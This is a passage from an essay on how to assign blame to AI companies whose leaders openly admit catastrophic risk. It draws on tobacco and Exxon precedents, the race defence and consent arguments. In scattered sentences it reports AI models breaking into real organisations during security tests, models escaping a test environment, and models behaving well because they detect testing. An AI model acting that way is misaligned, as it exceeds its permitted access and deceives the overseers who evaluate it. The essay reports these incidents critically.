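If these results carry over to AI, an admission removes the extra penalty for hypocrisy but leaves the rest of the blame in place. Participants compared the honest hypocrite with a silent wrongdoer, who is still blamed for the wrong itself. Amodei would be judged no worse than an executive who built the same models without comment. The final study also suggests that candour about one matter doesn't excuse deception about another. A company would get no credit for speaking frankly about extinction if it turned out to have hidden a break-in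 by one of its models.

Other research makes even this limited forgiveness doubtful. *Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal* reports two studies with 962 people, who blamed someone more for damaging the environment if that person had also spoken out for climate protection. Speaking out is not the same as confessing, so this doesn't contradict Jordan's fourth study. But executives often speak out without quite confessing, saying that AI is dangerous and that the world should be careful while leaving listeners to infer that their own company is part of the danger.

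Executives who defend their decision to go ahead may be judged more harshly than those who regret it. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty*, a set of six studies with 3,545 participants, looked at people who openly said that it is sometimes okay to lie and behaved accordingly. Despite their consistency, this stance could harm their social standing more than hypocrisy would have. An executive who argues that a 10% risk of catastrophe is worth running is much closer to these people, who say the rule has exceptions, than to an honest hypocrite, who upholds the rule and admits breaking it.

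*Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy*, by O'Connor, Effron and Lucas, contrasts Jordan's theory of hypocrisy with a rival account, in which hypocrites enjoy "undeserved moral benefits". On that view, a company can be hypocritical without deceiving anyone. If Anthropic wins customers through its reputation for caution while racing as hard as other developers, people may resent that reputation even though the company has told them about the danger.

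### The accused as adviser

Gamson's identity component requires a "they" who oppose the "we" of the movement. Exxon's executives fit that role well because they disputed what campaigners said. Amodei, by contrast, responded to Coxon's accusations by telling CNN that he mostly agreed with them. Campaigners who want to slow AI down now have good reason to quote him as an authority, which makes it awkward for them to also call him the culprit.

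People seem to credit those who warn them with knowing their subject. In *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, Boyer and Parren (2015) asked participants to compare pairs of product descriptions, supposedly written by employees of the businesses concerned. The two descriptions were almost identical, but only one mentioned a danger. The first study had 111 participants after the researchers excluded those who finished suspiciously fast. Of these, 73% thought the writer who warned of leeches on an Amazon trek was the more competent, 69% chose the writer who warned that a program might damage a hard disk, and 56% chose the one who warned that a stew could turn bitter.

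Another 129 participants compared the same warnings with drawbacks that weren't dangerous, such as a confusing manual. Between 60% and 73% still chose the author who gave the warning, so negative information alone doesn't explain the effect. Boyer and Parren conclude that a warning makes its source seem more competent but doesn't improve people's opinion of the source in general.

An executive who seems to understand the danger will be invited to advise governments, whether or not anyone likes him. But the experiments involved everyday hazards that a customer could avoid by following advice such as not pressing certain keys. Ordinary people can do nothing comparable about a warning of extinction. The warning may still appeal to politicians, who can act on it by asking the experts what rules to write. Ursula von der Leyen's praise for the companies' voluntary rules in 2023 may be an example.

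Accusers who are careful can use a developer's admission as evidence and still blame the developer. Prosecutors use the testimony of accomplices without pretending that they are innocent, although they often have to offer leniency in return. Campaigners may likewise have to soften their attacks on an ally inside the industry to keep him cooperating. The damage to the campaign could also be smaller than Gamson's theory implies because, as Polletta and Chen pointed out, nobody has established that an effective frame needs a clear adversary.

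### The race defence

An executive who has admitted the danger can still be accused of recklessness, and has to argue that the risk is justified. The usual argument, the race defence, is that a company that stops alone only hands the lead to less careful rivals. Coxon described colleagues at Anthropic who reasoned this way. The defence depends on the admission, because a company can hardly claim to be making a technology safer while denying that it is dangerous. While Exxon was calling the science unsettled, it could not have argued that it drilled for oil to keep worse companies from doing so.

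The argument is that other companies will build advanced AI whatever this one does, and that this company is more careful than they are, or can make them more careful through its example, its research and its influence on lawmakers. To have that influence, the argument goes, it must build models about as capable as theirs, and if it does, the total risk to the world will be lower than if it had stayed out.

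Some invented numbers show how much depends on the last step. (The 25% below has nothing to do with Amodei's estimate.) Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 25% if a firm abstains and 20% if it takes part. The firm claims to have reduced the risk by five percentage points. But this assumes that its arrival doesn't make the others go faster. A new competitor may attract more investment to the whole field and push rivals to release models before they have tested them properly. If this adds *s* points of risk, then:

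net reduction = 25 − (20 + *s*) = 5 − *s*

| Risk added by speeding everyone up (illustrative) | Total risk if the firm takes part | Compared with abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 20% | 5 points lower |
| 3 points | 23% | 2 points lower |
| 5 points | 25% | No difference |
| 8 points | 28% | 3 points higher |

An added risk of five points cancels the claimed benefit. Above that, the firm makes the world more dangerous, even if it is exactly as careful as it says. A firm that considers only its own safety work will tend to miss this, because the harm appears in other companies' behaviour.

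The defence can also be sound for each firm but fail for the industry. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk is 20% if three firms all continue, 25% if any one of them stops alone, and 5% if they all stop. Each firm can truthfully say that stopping alone would make things worse, yet together they are running a risk 15 points higher than if they all stopped. An accuser who blames one firm will hear the race defence, and one who blames all three will be told that no firm controls the others.

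This gives the defence a condition that outsiders can check. A firm that continues only because of the race should want the race to end and be willing to give something up to end it. Amodei's call for coordinated pacing fits that description. Coxon later claimed that the companies offer only "lip service" to slowing down. If true, that would defeat the defence, as would evidence that a company had lobbied against binding limits that applied equally to its rivals.

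Nobody can measure the 25% or the 20%, but evidence could show whether the firm probably raised or lowered the risk. The main evidence about speed is how rivals responded when the firm entered the field or released a strong model. If their internal plans show that they brought forward a launch or cut short a round of testing in response, that would count heavily against the defence. The defence is also stronger if the firm's researchers would otherwise have joined a less careful laboratory, and weaker if its investors would have put their money into something other than AI.

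Anthropic's claim to be more careful has to be tested by comparing the company with its rivals. The share of its computing power that goes to safety means little without the same figure for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Incidents are also informative, and both Anthropic's models and OpenAI's agents have broken into real systems. If Anthropic says it improves other companies by example, its rivals should have adopted its safety methods sooner than they would have otherwise. This is difficult to prove, but there would be some evidence of it in their published policies.

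The hardest thing to estimate is how much risk a given acceleration adds. Losing six months might matter very little, or researchers might have learned to control the system in that time. A firm could at least state in advance what result would convince it that taking part does more harm than good, and show outsiders the forecasts of rivals' behaviour it relied on. Most of the relevant documents belong to the companies, so an accuser can fairly ask a firm that relies on the race defence to produce them.

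## How an admission can strengthen the accusation

Even if the companies never produce those documents, their executives have already given accusers evidence that they knew of the risk, which Exxon's critics had to find in archives. An executive who says his product could kill everyone can't later claim he didn't know it was dangerous. An accuser can build a case on that knowledge without alleging that anybody lied.

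The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) begins *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* with a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You say no. The driver has been honest about the risk, but if he jumped anyway, his honesty would count against him, because he couldn't say that he had overlooked the danger or thought you didn't mind.

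The case against AI developers has a similar structure, with five premises:

1. The developers believe that their work carries a substantial risk of catastrophe.
2. They carry on with it.
3. The people exposed to the risk have not agreed to it.
4. Carrying on does not reduce other risks by more than it adds, and nothing else justifies it.
5. Anyone who knowingly exposes other people to a substantial risk, without their agreement or a justification, wrongs them.

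If all five are true, the developers are wronging the rest of us, whether or not they have lied. An accuser could have made a version of this argument against Exxon even if it had printed its 1982 primer in every newspaper, though he would have had to deal with the fact that people needed the oil.

### How much risk is too much

Häggström calls the idea that AI executives might be unaware of the danger "untenable," given how often they have discussed it. Since he wrote, an OpenAI board member has said much the same as the company's critics. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment research, joined its board and safety committee in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes him as expecting that "we will permanently lose control" of superintelligence if people build it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die.

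It is harder to say where a risk becomes substantial. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, suggested in 2023 that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept before wanting AI development halted. He put his own at 2%, reasoning that many other things threaten humanity and that AI might save us from them. Häggström doesn't state his own figure, but he says it is far below the present risk, which he puts well into double digits.

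He also works out what a very small risk would mean. If a model had a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would be

0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000

Häggström doesn't treat this as decisive, because philosophers disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous harms. That dispute matters little at the probabilities insiders give. Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, so the same calculation gives at least 800 million expected deaths.

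Häggström is right that a tolerable risk for the whole of AI development would not be tolerable for every new model. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. Successive models aren't really independent, since engineers learn from each one, but the risk still accumulates.

His main example is less convincing. Just before OpenAI released GPT-5, he compared Altman's decision with the taxi driver's. But Altman almost certainly didn't think GPT-5 had a 10% chance of ending humanity. The alarming estimates mostly concern more capable systems that nobody has built, and Hubinger himself regards the danger from current models as small. So a developer can admit that superintelligence would be very dangerous and still deny that selling today's chatbots exposes anyone to much risk.

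### An admirable statement from ExxonMobil

Scott Alexander challenged this defence with a thought experiment in his 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. Suppose ExxonMobil publishes a wonderful statement on climate change. The company calls preventing climate change its core value, has listened at length to the leading environmentalists, and promises to do everything they want "in the future, when climate change starts to be a real threat". An environmentalist would be pleased at first, then wonder whether warming becomes a threat at any single moment, whether that moment has already passed, and whether the company means to keep pumping oil until then. Alexander felt the same about OpenAI's statement, which promised great care later but announced no plan to slow down now.

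Alexander admits that the comparison is imperfect, because every additional fraction of a degree of warming does some harm, whereas AI may do very little until it passes a certain level of ability. But a harmless model can still speed up the arrival of dangerous ones. In 2022, forecasters on Metaculus expected superintelligence around 2043, which would have left about twenty years for research on how to control it. After rapid progress that OpenAI helped bring about, the forecast moved to 2031, leaving eight years, though Alexander thought the forecasters had probably overreacted. In his oil version, environmentalists expect to have solar power ready by 2045, but ExxonMobil invents a super-oil that puts the major cities under water by 2031.

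OpenAI argued in its defence that releasing weaker models gradually gives people time to adapt. Alexander replied that a company with that aim would release one model, wait until society had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could, and only then release another. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot the following February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

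Alexander then guessed at some better arguments for speed. A careful company might build up a lead now and use it later, when extra time for safety research would be worth more. Fast progress today might use up easy improvements that a future AI could otherwise use to advance suddenly. An early scare might also persuade governments to act while there was still time. He doubted all of this, because leads in AI had tended to vanish within months and the plan depended on companies and governments behaving well later.

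The argument about an early scare has held up best. After two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a test environment in 2026, Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the July letter on pacing AI, according to Fortune (2026). But the letter asks the US government for help, which is still some way from a slowdown.

A developer's promise to be careful later becomes less persuasive as the dangerous systems get closer. Amodei wrote in September that AI might be able to lead a takeover of the internet within six to twelve months. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Coxon accuses the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". A developer who believes the dangerous systems are that close, and is working towards them, is carrying on in the sense the argument requires. He may still intend to stop before the last step, so an accuser should ask him what evidence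 would make him stop and whether anything binds his company to do so.

### Consent from eight billion people

Häggström writes that Altman has asked "very few or perhaps none" of the people whose lives he may be risking, whereas the taxi driver at least asked his passengers.

In medicine, informed consent means that a patient who understands the risks can refuse. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson on why this is hard to extend to large engineering projects. Hardly anyone could build anything if everyone affected had a veto, but without one the arrangement would not be informed consent. Häggström concludes that AI companies need democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed about it. In August 2025 he saw no sign that either condition was being met.

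A developer could answer that elected governments have heard the warnings since 2023 and let the companies continue. This has some force, because we usually let governments decide about reactors and chemical plants without asking every neighbour. But a government has to decide to license a reactor or chemical plant, and one that has merely failed to pass a law on AI has not weighed the risk and accepted it. The American government also can't consent on behalf of people in India or Nigeria, who would die in the same catastrophe.

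The companies also cannot claim that their customers accepted the risk, as cigarette makers used to argue in court about smokers. Paying for a chatbot does not mean agreeing to risk a catastrophe, and people who have never used one are in just as much danger.

An admission matters to consent because people can't agree to a danger they have never heard of. But a doctor who lists a drug's side effects still has to wait for the patient to agree before injecting it. AI executives have told the public about the risk and gone ahead without the public's agreement.

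### Who has to prove that the risk is worth it

The race defence is the developers' main reply to the premise that nothing justifies carrying on. Since nobody can measure whether a company's participation raises or lowers the total risk, the burden of proof matters a great deal. Häggström places it on developers, who he says should "convincingly demonstrate" before deployment that the risk is small. That seems fair, because they chose to create the risk, know most about it and will collect the profits.

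He doesn't think they can do it with their present safety tests. No finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet. A clever model may behave well because it has noticed that it is being tested. A dangerous model can also do harm during testing, before the company decides whether to release it. This happened in 2026, when models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations during security tests.

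Other industries already work under such a burden. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe. The comparison is fair in referring to the next generation, because Hubinger also fears future systems more than current ones. In other respects it makes the AI companies look better than they should, because a nervous passenger can get off the plane, and Boeing's new aircraft would not kill people who had stayed at home.

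Axios also raises the objection that engineers can calculate how often aircraft crash, whereas a researcher's 10% may be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty". But a safety chief who said that he was deeply uncertain, and that his best guess was one in ten, would hardly reassure anyone. Boeing also couldn't justify the aircraft by saying that Airbus would build one anyway, because a regulator could ground both. AI developers can make that argument only because nobody has the power to stop them all, which is a good reason to look at what they have done about regulation.

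The founders also helped create the race they now describe as a constraint. According to Häggström, DeepMind set out to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and later xAI distrusted OpenAI. He accepts that such motives explain why the companies compete, but adds that an explanation "is not automatically an excuse". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, who compared the situation to people "super concerned about climate change" having founded the three biggest oil companies, and said you might think something was going wrong.

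Aaronson's hope that AI will protect us from other dangers is a separate justification, and it should be compared with building AI later and more carefully, rather than never building it. Suppose, for illustration, that wars, pandemics and all other dangers besides AI carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. A five-year delay would then expose humanity to about half a percentage point of risk that AI might have prevented. If the delay reduced the danger from AI from 10% to 9%, it would be justified on these grounds. A developer who relies on Aaronson's argument needs to show that the other dangers are much greater than this, or that extra time would barely reduce the danger from AI.

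The least controversial premise is that it is wrong to knowingly impose such risks. Drivers endanger pedestrians every day without asking them, but the risk from each careful driver is tiny, most people benefit from the roads, and the law limits speed and drinking. None of this would excuse a driver who believed his trip had a 10% chance of killing everyone in town.

### What concealment adds

Häggström's closest precedent for risking everyone's life was also a secret. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some physicists wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them concluded that this was very unlikely, though they still wrote in a report dated 1946 that further work was "highly desirable". The people in charge had not ruled the danger out completely, but they thought it remote, so their decision is easier to defend than one to accept a 10% risk. Still,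 ordinary citizens could not object to the test because they did not know about it.

Concealing a danger deprives people of the chance to protect themselves, and how much that matters depends on what they could have done with the truth. A smoker who learns that cigarettes cause cancer can quit, but someone who learns that AI may cause human extinction can't avoid that risk by not using AI. The only protection is political, through laws and treaties. An AI executive's candour is therefore less useful to an individual listener than a cigarette maker's would have been, unless it helps people to act together.

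Concealment is also evidence of a guilty mind, because people seldom go to much trouble to hide what they consider acceptable. Amodei and Altman have stated their beliefs, so an accuser doesn't need that inference against them. Their openness suggests that they think they are justified, or perhaps that they expect no consequences, but not that they underestimated the danger.

Deceiving the public is also wrong in itself, and Exxon's deception would have been wrong even if the planet hadn't warmed. A company that admits the risk avoids that wrong and deserves some credit. A driver who sounds his horn before speeding through a crowd is better than one who doesn't, provided people have room to jump aside. An AI company that warns the public and then opposes laws that might protect people makes it harder for them to act on the warning.

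### Saying one thing and doing another

In August 2026 dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, published an open letter about cyberattacks carried out by AI. They warned of a "limited window" to prepare, and asked governments to fund cyber defence and give hospitals, water utilities and local authorities access to defensive AI. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* reports the response of Public Citizen, an American watchdog group. JB Branch, who directs its work on federal AI policy, said the industry had fought regulation for years and now wanted government help with a problem it had created. He argued that if the threat justified urgent public action, it also justified "binding rules, independent oversight, and accountability" for the companies.

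Branch's point about consistency is hard to answer. A company can't reasonably call a danger an emergency when it wants public spending and speculation when a legislature proposes limits. But he names no bill that OpenAI or Anthropic opposed, and the letter dealt with cyberattacks, a much smaller danger than extinction. He also treats the industry as a single body, though a charge of hypocrisy requires the same company to have given the warning and fought the rule. Nvidia may be mistaken or greedy when it resists regulation, but its chief executive isn't contradicting himself, because he says the danger is exaggerated.

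Accusers have similar trouble with political spending. Leading the Future, which campaigns for the AI industry, is a network of super PACs, American political committees that can raise unlimited sums. According to Transformer, it is backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million, and claims to have raised $140 million. Spending on that scale could defeat many candidates who favour strict rules. To use it as evidence of hypocrisy, though, an accuser has to identify donors who have also warned of catastrophe, and distinguish their personal donations from their companies' positions.

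Some of the spending may have little to do with beliefs about AI. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Common Dreams summarises, technology companies that gave heavily to Donald Trump were hurrying to donate to Democrats before the 2026 midterm elections, partly from fear that a Democratic majority would subpoena their records. (Campaigners might find those records more useful than anything the companies have said in public.)

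The evidence against Anthropic is more specific because it concerns the company's own promise. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped the pledge. Under the revised policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

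Anthropic made the change openly, so this was not a lie. The new condition also fits the race defence, since a company that stops while its rivals are level with it gives up its influence. But two companies that are level would each have a reason to continue, and a close race is when they are most tempted to cut corners. The old pledge specified what would make Anthropic stop, but under the new policy that depends partly on how fast its competitors are going.

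Alexander had foreseen this kind of problem with OpenAI. Its charter promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, for example one with a better than even chance of succeeding within two years. He liked the promise but wondered who would judge the odds or decide which rivals counted as safety-conscious. He wanted OpenAI to publish firmer triggers so that nobody could change the criteria later. Anthropic's revision suggests that even a clear trigger is of limited use if the company can rewrite its promise.

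The companies' defenders can point to conduct that fits the warnings. Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026. Anthropic has agreed to admit outside evaluators whether or not its rivals do. OpenAI also announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said later that month that it had suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. Fortune (2026) links such pauses partly to the July letter, but adds that both companies were reportedly working on more powerful models at the same time.

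These actions make it unfair to say that the companies only talk, but they are weaker evidence that the companies would accept a serious restriction. A pause of a few weeks after an embarrassing accident restricts a company far less than a law that could halt a project for years. OpenAI's support for national rules will be stronger evidence once the company has backed a particular bill with real penalties. A weak national law could even help the companies if it replaced stricter state ones. Lobbying records could settle much of this, because they show what a company asked legislators to remove. They could provide evidence for the charge of hypocrisy, as the archives did for the charge that Exxon knew.

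The case built on the five premises would survive even if the companies were entirely consistent, because a developer that lobbied hard for strict limits while running a 10% risk of catastrophe would still be running that risk. Evidence of obstruction strengthens the accusation by removing the best excuse, that the company would gladly stop if everyone were made to stop together.

### Blaming leaders or staff

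Many of the people who build the models share the executives' fears. The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed researchers at the leading laboratories. According to *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, they acknowledge the risks and build anyway. Their reasons include optimism, a belief that nobody can stop the technology, and a hope of creating humanity's "worthy successor". If the argument applies to Amodei, it may apply to them too.

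Some campaigners say an admission strengthens the accusation. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Shapira interviews Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, which wants to halt the development of advanced AI. She criticises employees of both companies by name, along with several well-known writers on AI safety whom she accuses of selling out. Elmore called the researcher Joe Carlsmith a sellout after he announced in late 2025 that he was joining Anthropic. In the announcement, he made the same kind of admission as Amodei, writing that companies like Anthropic were building something with a significant chance of destroying humanity's future.

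The psychologist Geoffrey Miller has argued along similar lines. *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* (Akash, 2023) records a reply in which he described OpenAI, DeepMind and other companies that he thought weren't taking the danger seriously as "the real X risks", meaning existential risks. He has since called for campaigners to stigmatise employees and investors as well as chief executives. He argues that people judge other people rather than abstract forces such as competition, and that campaigners won't seem to believe their own accusation if they say someone is gambling with children's lives but treat that person as a respected colleague. He would lift the stigma from employees who resigned and told the public what they had seen.

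His point about credibility is good and agrees with Gamson's view that an injustice needs human actors behind it. Critics in the same circles reply that campaigners can condemn a person's work without calling the person evil, and that calling someone evil ends the conversation. Safety researchers inside the companies have said that such attacks make them less willing to engage with their attackers. This matters because campaigners depend on insiders like Coxon and Hubinger for some of their best evidence.

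Responsibility also differs between a chief executive like Amodei, who can decide to delay a model, and a junior engineer, who usually can't. The engineer might say that the company would hire someone else, but this is the race defence on a smaller scale and has the same weakness if everyone uses it. A safety researcher can say more plausibly that the work reduces the danger, although it may also help the company sell its models. These differences are a reason to put most of the blame on the people who set the pace of development, and to judge employees by the work they do at the company.

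### The attack on Altman's home

The dispute over blame became more serious on 10 April 2026, when somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco before dawn. It set an exterior gate on fire but injured nobody. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, travelled there to kill the chief executive of an AI company. Prosecutors allege that he then went to the company's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police say they found him with kerosene and a document that called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses.

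These are allegations, and he has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. After his first court appearance in April, his lawyer told reporters that the case was "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that she said in July he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and that the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

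The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) describes how some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence. The suspect did have a connection to one campaign group, PauseAI. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. He held no role in the group and attended none of its events. PauseAI wrote that it "unequivocally condemns this attack", and called violence against anyone the opposite of what it stands for. This is PauseAI's own account, but a moderator who had begun deleting his messages stopped once the group realised that investigators might need them. KRDO reports that elsewhere online he had talked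 about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of killing the head of an American health insurer in 2024.

The critics' objection deserves an answer, because a person who believes that a few named men may soon kill everyone could conclude that killing them first is self-defence. But if the warning is dangerous, the executives share the blame, because they have repeated it for a decade. After the attack, Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" while asking people to calm their rhetoric, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*. The argument against the developers also applies to the attacker, who endangered a family and security guards without their consent. He also had no good reason to think the attack would help, since a company can replace its chief executive.

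Careless language is different from warning people. The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to "burn them down", meaning the laboratories. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the technology down. Campaigners who publish staff names beside talk of mass murder take a similar risk with how strangers will interpret their words.

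Transformer argues that organised protest makes violence less likely, noting that decades of dire warnings about the climate did not bring a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because few climate activists believe that a handful of executives could kill everybody within ten years. PauseAI likewise says that the alternative to peaceful movements is desperate individuals acting alone. The suspect's history does not fit that view well, because he had found a peaceful movement and its moderators had even warned him. But he sent only 34 messages in two years, which suggests he was not very involved.

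## What happened when tobacco and oil companies stopped denying

Campaigners have previously dealt with companies that admit their product is dangerous. American cigarette makers began to concede the main facts about smoking in 1997, and Exxon publicly accepted in 2006 that greenhouse gases pose a risk. Both admissions came after accusers had built their case largely on the companies' denials.

### Liggett's bargain

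The Liggett Group, the weakest cigarette company, was the first to end its denials. In March 1997 it acknowledged that smoking causes cancer and heart disease, that nicotine is addictive, and that the industry marketed cigarettes to minors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Company Admits Smoking Leads to Cancer*, Liggett had less than 2% of the American market, and its owner, Bennett LeBow, feared "potentially bankrupting judgments". The admission was part of a settlement with 18 states, in which Liggett promised them a quarter of its pre-tax profits for 25 years, or about $2 million a year at the previous year's profits. The states mostly wanted its documents, and its employees' testimony against the larger companies.

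Few people can have thought that Liggett had just discovered the truth. LeBow had testified in 1993 that he did not believe tobacco was addictive, and his rivals now released the transcript. A year later Liggett settled with more states, and the *Settlement Agreement* (1998) required LeBow to state that Liggett accepted the findings of the Surgeon General and medical researchers about lung cancer and nicotine, and that it would "continue to engage in the activity of selling cigarettes to adults". In the same agreement, Liggett denied any wrongdoing.

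Like LeBow, AI executives describe a grave danger and then say they will carry on, but he could at least promise to warn the adults who chose to take the risk.

Liggett's admission threatened its rivals because it came with documents. Four rivals persuaded a North Carolina judge to bar the release of papers they considered privileged. Amodei also accused his own industry when he said that "for too long the industry lied" about AI, but he produced no documents, and no rival has gone to court to stop him.

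### Philip Morris concedes in stages

Philip Morris, the market leader, said that Liggett's settlement "changes nothing", but it began making concessions seven months later. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018) traces the shift through 153 internal company documents. In October 1997 Philip Morris told a Senate committee that smoking was "addictive" under some definitions, while insisting that a proper definition had to include intoxication. Two years later its website cited an "overwhelming medical and scientific consensus" that smoking causes disease. CBS News' *Philip Morris Smoke Defectors* noted that the company had not said it agreed with that consensus. Philip Morris did say so in October 2000, in a statement that The Christian Science Monitor's *A cigarettemaker's admission* (2000) describes as "quietly posted".

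Philip Morris had legal reasons to change its position. In 1998 it and three competitors agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years. Its executives hoped that smokers would find it harder to win damages if the company had warned them itself. The federal government then sued the industry for fraud in 1999, and Elias and colleagues explain that the new website let Philip Morris argue that it was unlikely to deceive anyone again. The company also needed to repair its reputation. According to *'Public enemy no. 1'*, its own research ranked it among the least trusted corporations in the United States by 2000. It spent $250 million on advertising to improve its image, and in 2001 it announced that it would rename itself Altria.

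These motives help to explain the wording of the admission, though they don't make it false. *The Development of Philip Morris's Position on Environmental Tobacco Smoke* (Drope, 2004), a report prepared for the World Health Organization, compared drafts of the website's section on second-hand smoke. The draft of 12 August 1999 said "we think" that official findings of harm owed more to politics than to "rigorous scientific analysis". By the end of the month an editor had weakened this to a concern that the findings "may have been" political. Philip Morris left the complaint off the later website, which advised the public to follow the conclusions of public health officials. The company never said whether it believed those conclusions, though its drafters had plainly had doubts.

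Anthropic's prospectus also reports other people's concerns about existential risk. The Philip Morris website suggests that critics can help change such wording. On the day the website appeared, campaigners complained that it attributed the facts to other people. The company stated its own agreement a year later, and Elias and colleagues credit criticism with pushing it to do so. Anthropic's critics could likewise ask it to state its own beliefs and how likely it thinks the worst outcome is.

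A plain admission can be incomplete. Philip Morris said publicly that nicotine makes smoking addictive, but its scientists believed that a smoker's psychology, friends and surroundings also contributed. Elias and colleagues think this matters because those surroundings include cigarette advertising, which the company controls. They work in tobacco control, and they warn that the surviving documents are fragmentary. The company was also less forthcoming when money was at stake. Friedman (2005), a lawyer at a tobacco control centre, reported that it was promoting its frank website on television while arguing in product liability cases that nobody had proved smoking causes disease.

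### From "you lied" to "then act"

The accusers adapted quickly. On 13 October 1999, the day Philip Morris launched the website, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Statement* (1999) called the company's words "a step in the right direction" and immediately turned to its years of deception. Three weeks later, 26 health, religious and education organisations published an open letter to the company's chief executive. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Advertising Campaign Launched; Philip Morris Must Change* (1999) summarises their demand that the company "Back up Words With Action", starting with youth smoking.

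Philip Morris stopped disputing the facts and instead denied responsibility. Its representative David Davies told a World Health Organization hearing in October 2000 that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer, but that the company "should not be responsible" for smokers' choices. Myers (2000), in *Statement*, written for the same campaign group, accused the company of "extraordinary cynicism". AI developers who use the race defence make a similar argument, but shift responsibility to their rivals rather than their customers.

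The admission gave politicians a good argument for regulation. Senator Dick Durbin thought that if any other company said such a thing about its product, it would call for "an immediate prohibition by Congress". But he told The Christian Science Monitor in the same interview, "I don't think anything will happen." His attempt to strengthen the warnings on cigarette packs had not even received a hearing. John Garrison, the president of the American Lung Association, suspected that Philip Morris had made the admission because it was sure it could handle Congress.

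Durbin's pessimism was mostly right in the short run, since Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over cigarettes until 2009. According to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Philip Morris Ads Aim to Avoid Real Change*, Philip Morris fought the FDA bill that health groups supported, offered a "loophole-filled alternative", and resisted higher cigarette taxes. That is an opponent's description, but OpenAI's call for national rules raises the same question of which bill it would accept.

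Critics have kept demanding action even as companies have changed their message several times. When Philip Morris later announced that it wanted a "smoke-free future", the anti-smoking group Truth Initiative answered in *If Philip Morris is serious about a "smoke-free future"* that the company should stop marketing cigarettes.

### Did attacking the industry still work?

Health campaigners use "denormalization" to mean making an industry's behaviour socially unacceptable, as distinct from warning people about its product. The best-studied example is the American "truth" campaign, which began in Florida in 1998 and went national in February 2000, four months after Philip Morris's website admission. Money from the states' settlement with the industry paid for it. The advertisements showed rebellious teenagers confronting cigarette companies and quoted the industry's old statements. In the best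 known, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to represent one day's deaths from tobacco.

Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence of a Dose—Response Relationship Between "truth" Antismoking Ads and Youth Smoking*, took advantage of the fact that some television markets received many more of the advertisements than others. They matched each market's exposure with a national survey that questions about 50,000 pupils a year, using the years 1997 to 1999 as a baseline. The US Justice Department's review site, CrimeSolutions, sets out their results. Between 1999 and 2002 the share of pupils who smoked fell by 7.3 percentage points, to 18%. The researchers estimated that without the campaign it would have fallen by 5.7 points, so the share of the decline due to the campaign was

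(7.3 − 5.7) ÷ 7.3 = 0.22

or about 22%, which amounted to roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers. A second study followed 8,904 adolescents from 1997 to 2004 and estimated that the campaign had kept about 456,000 people from starting.

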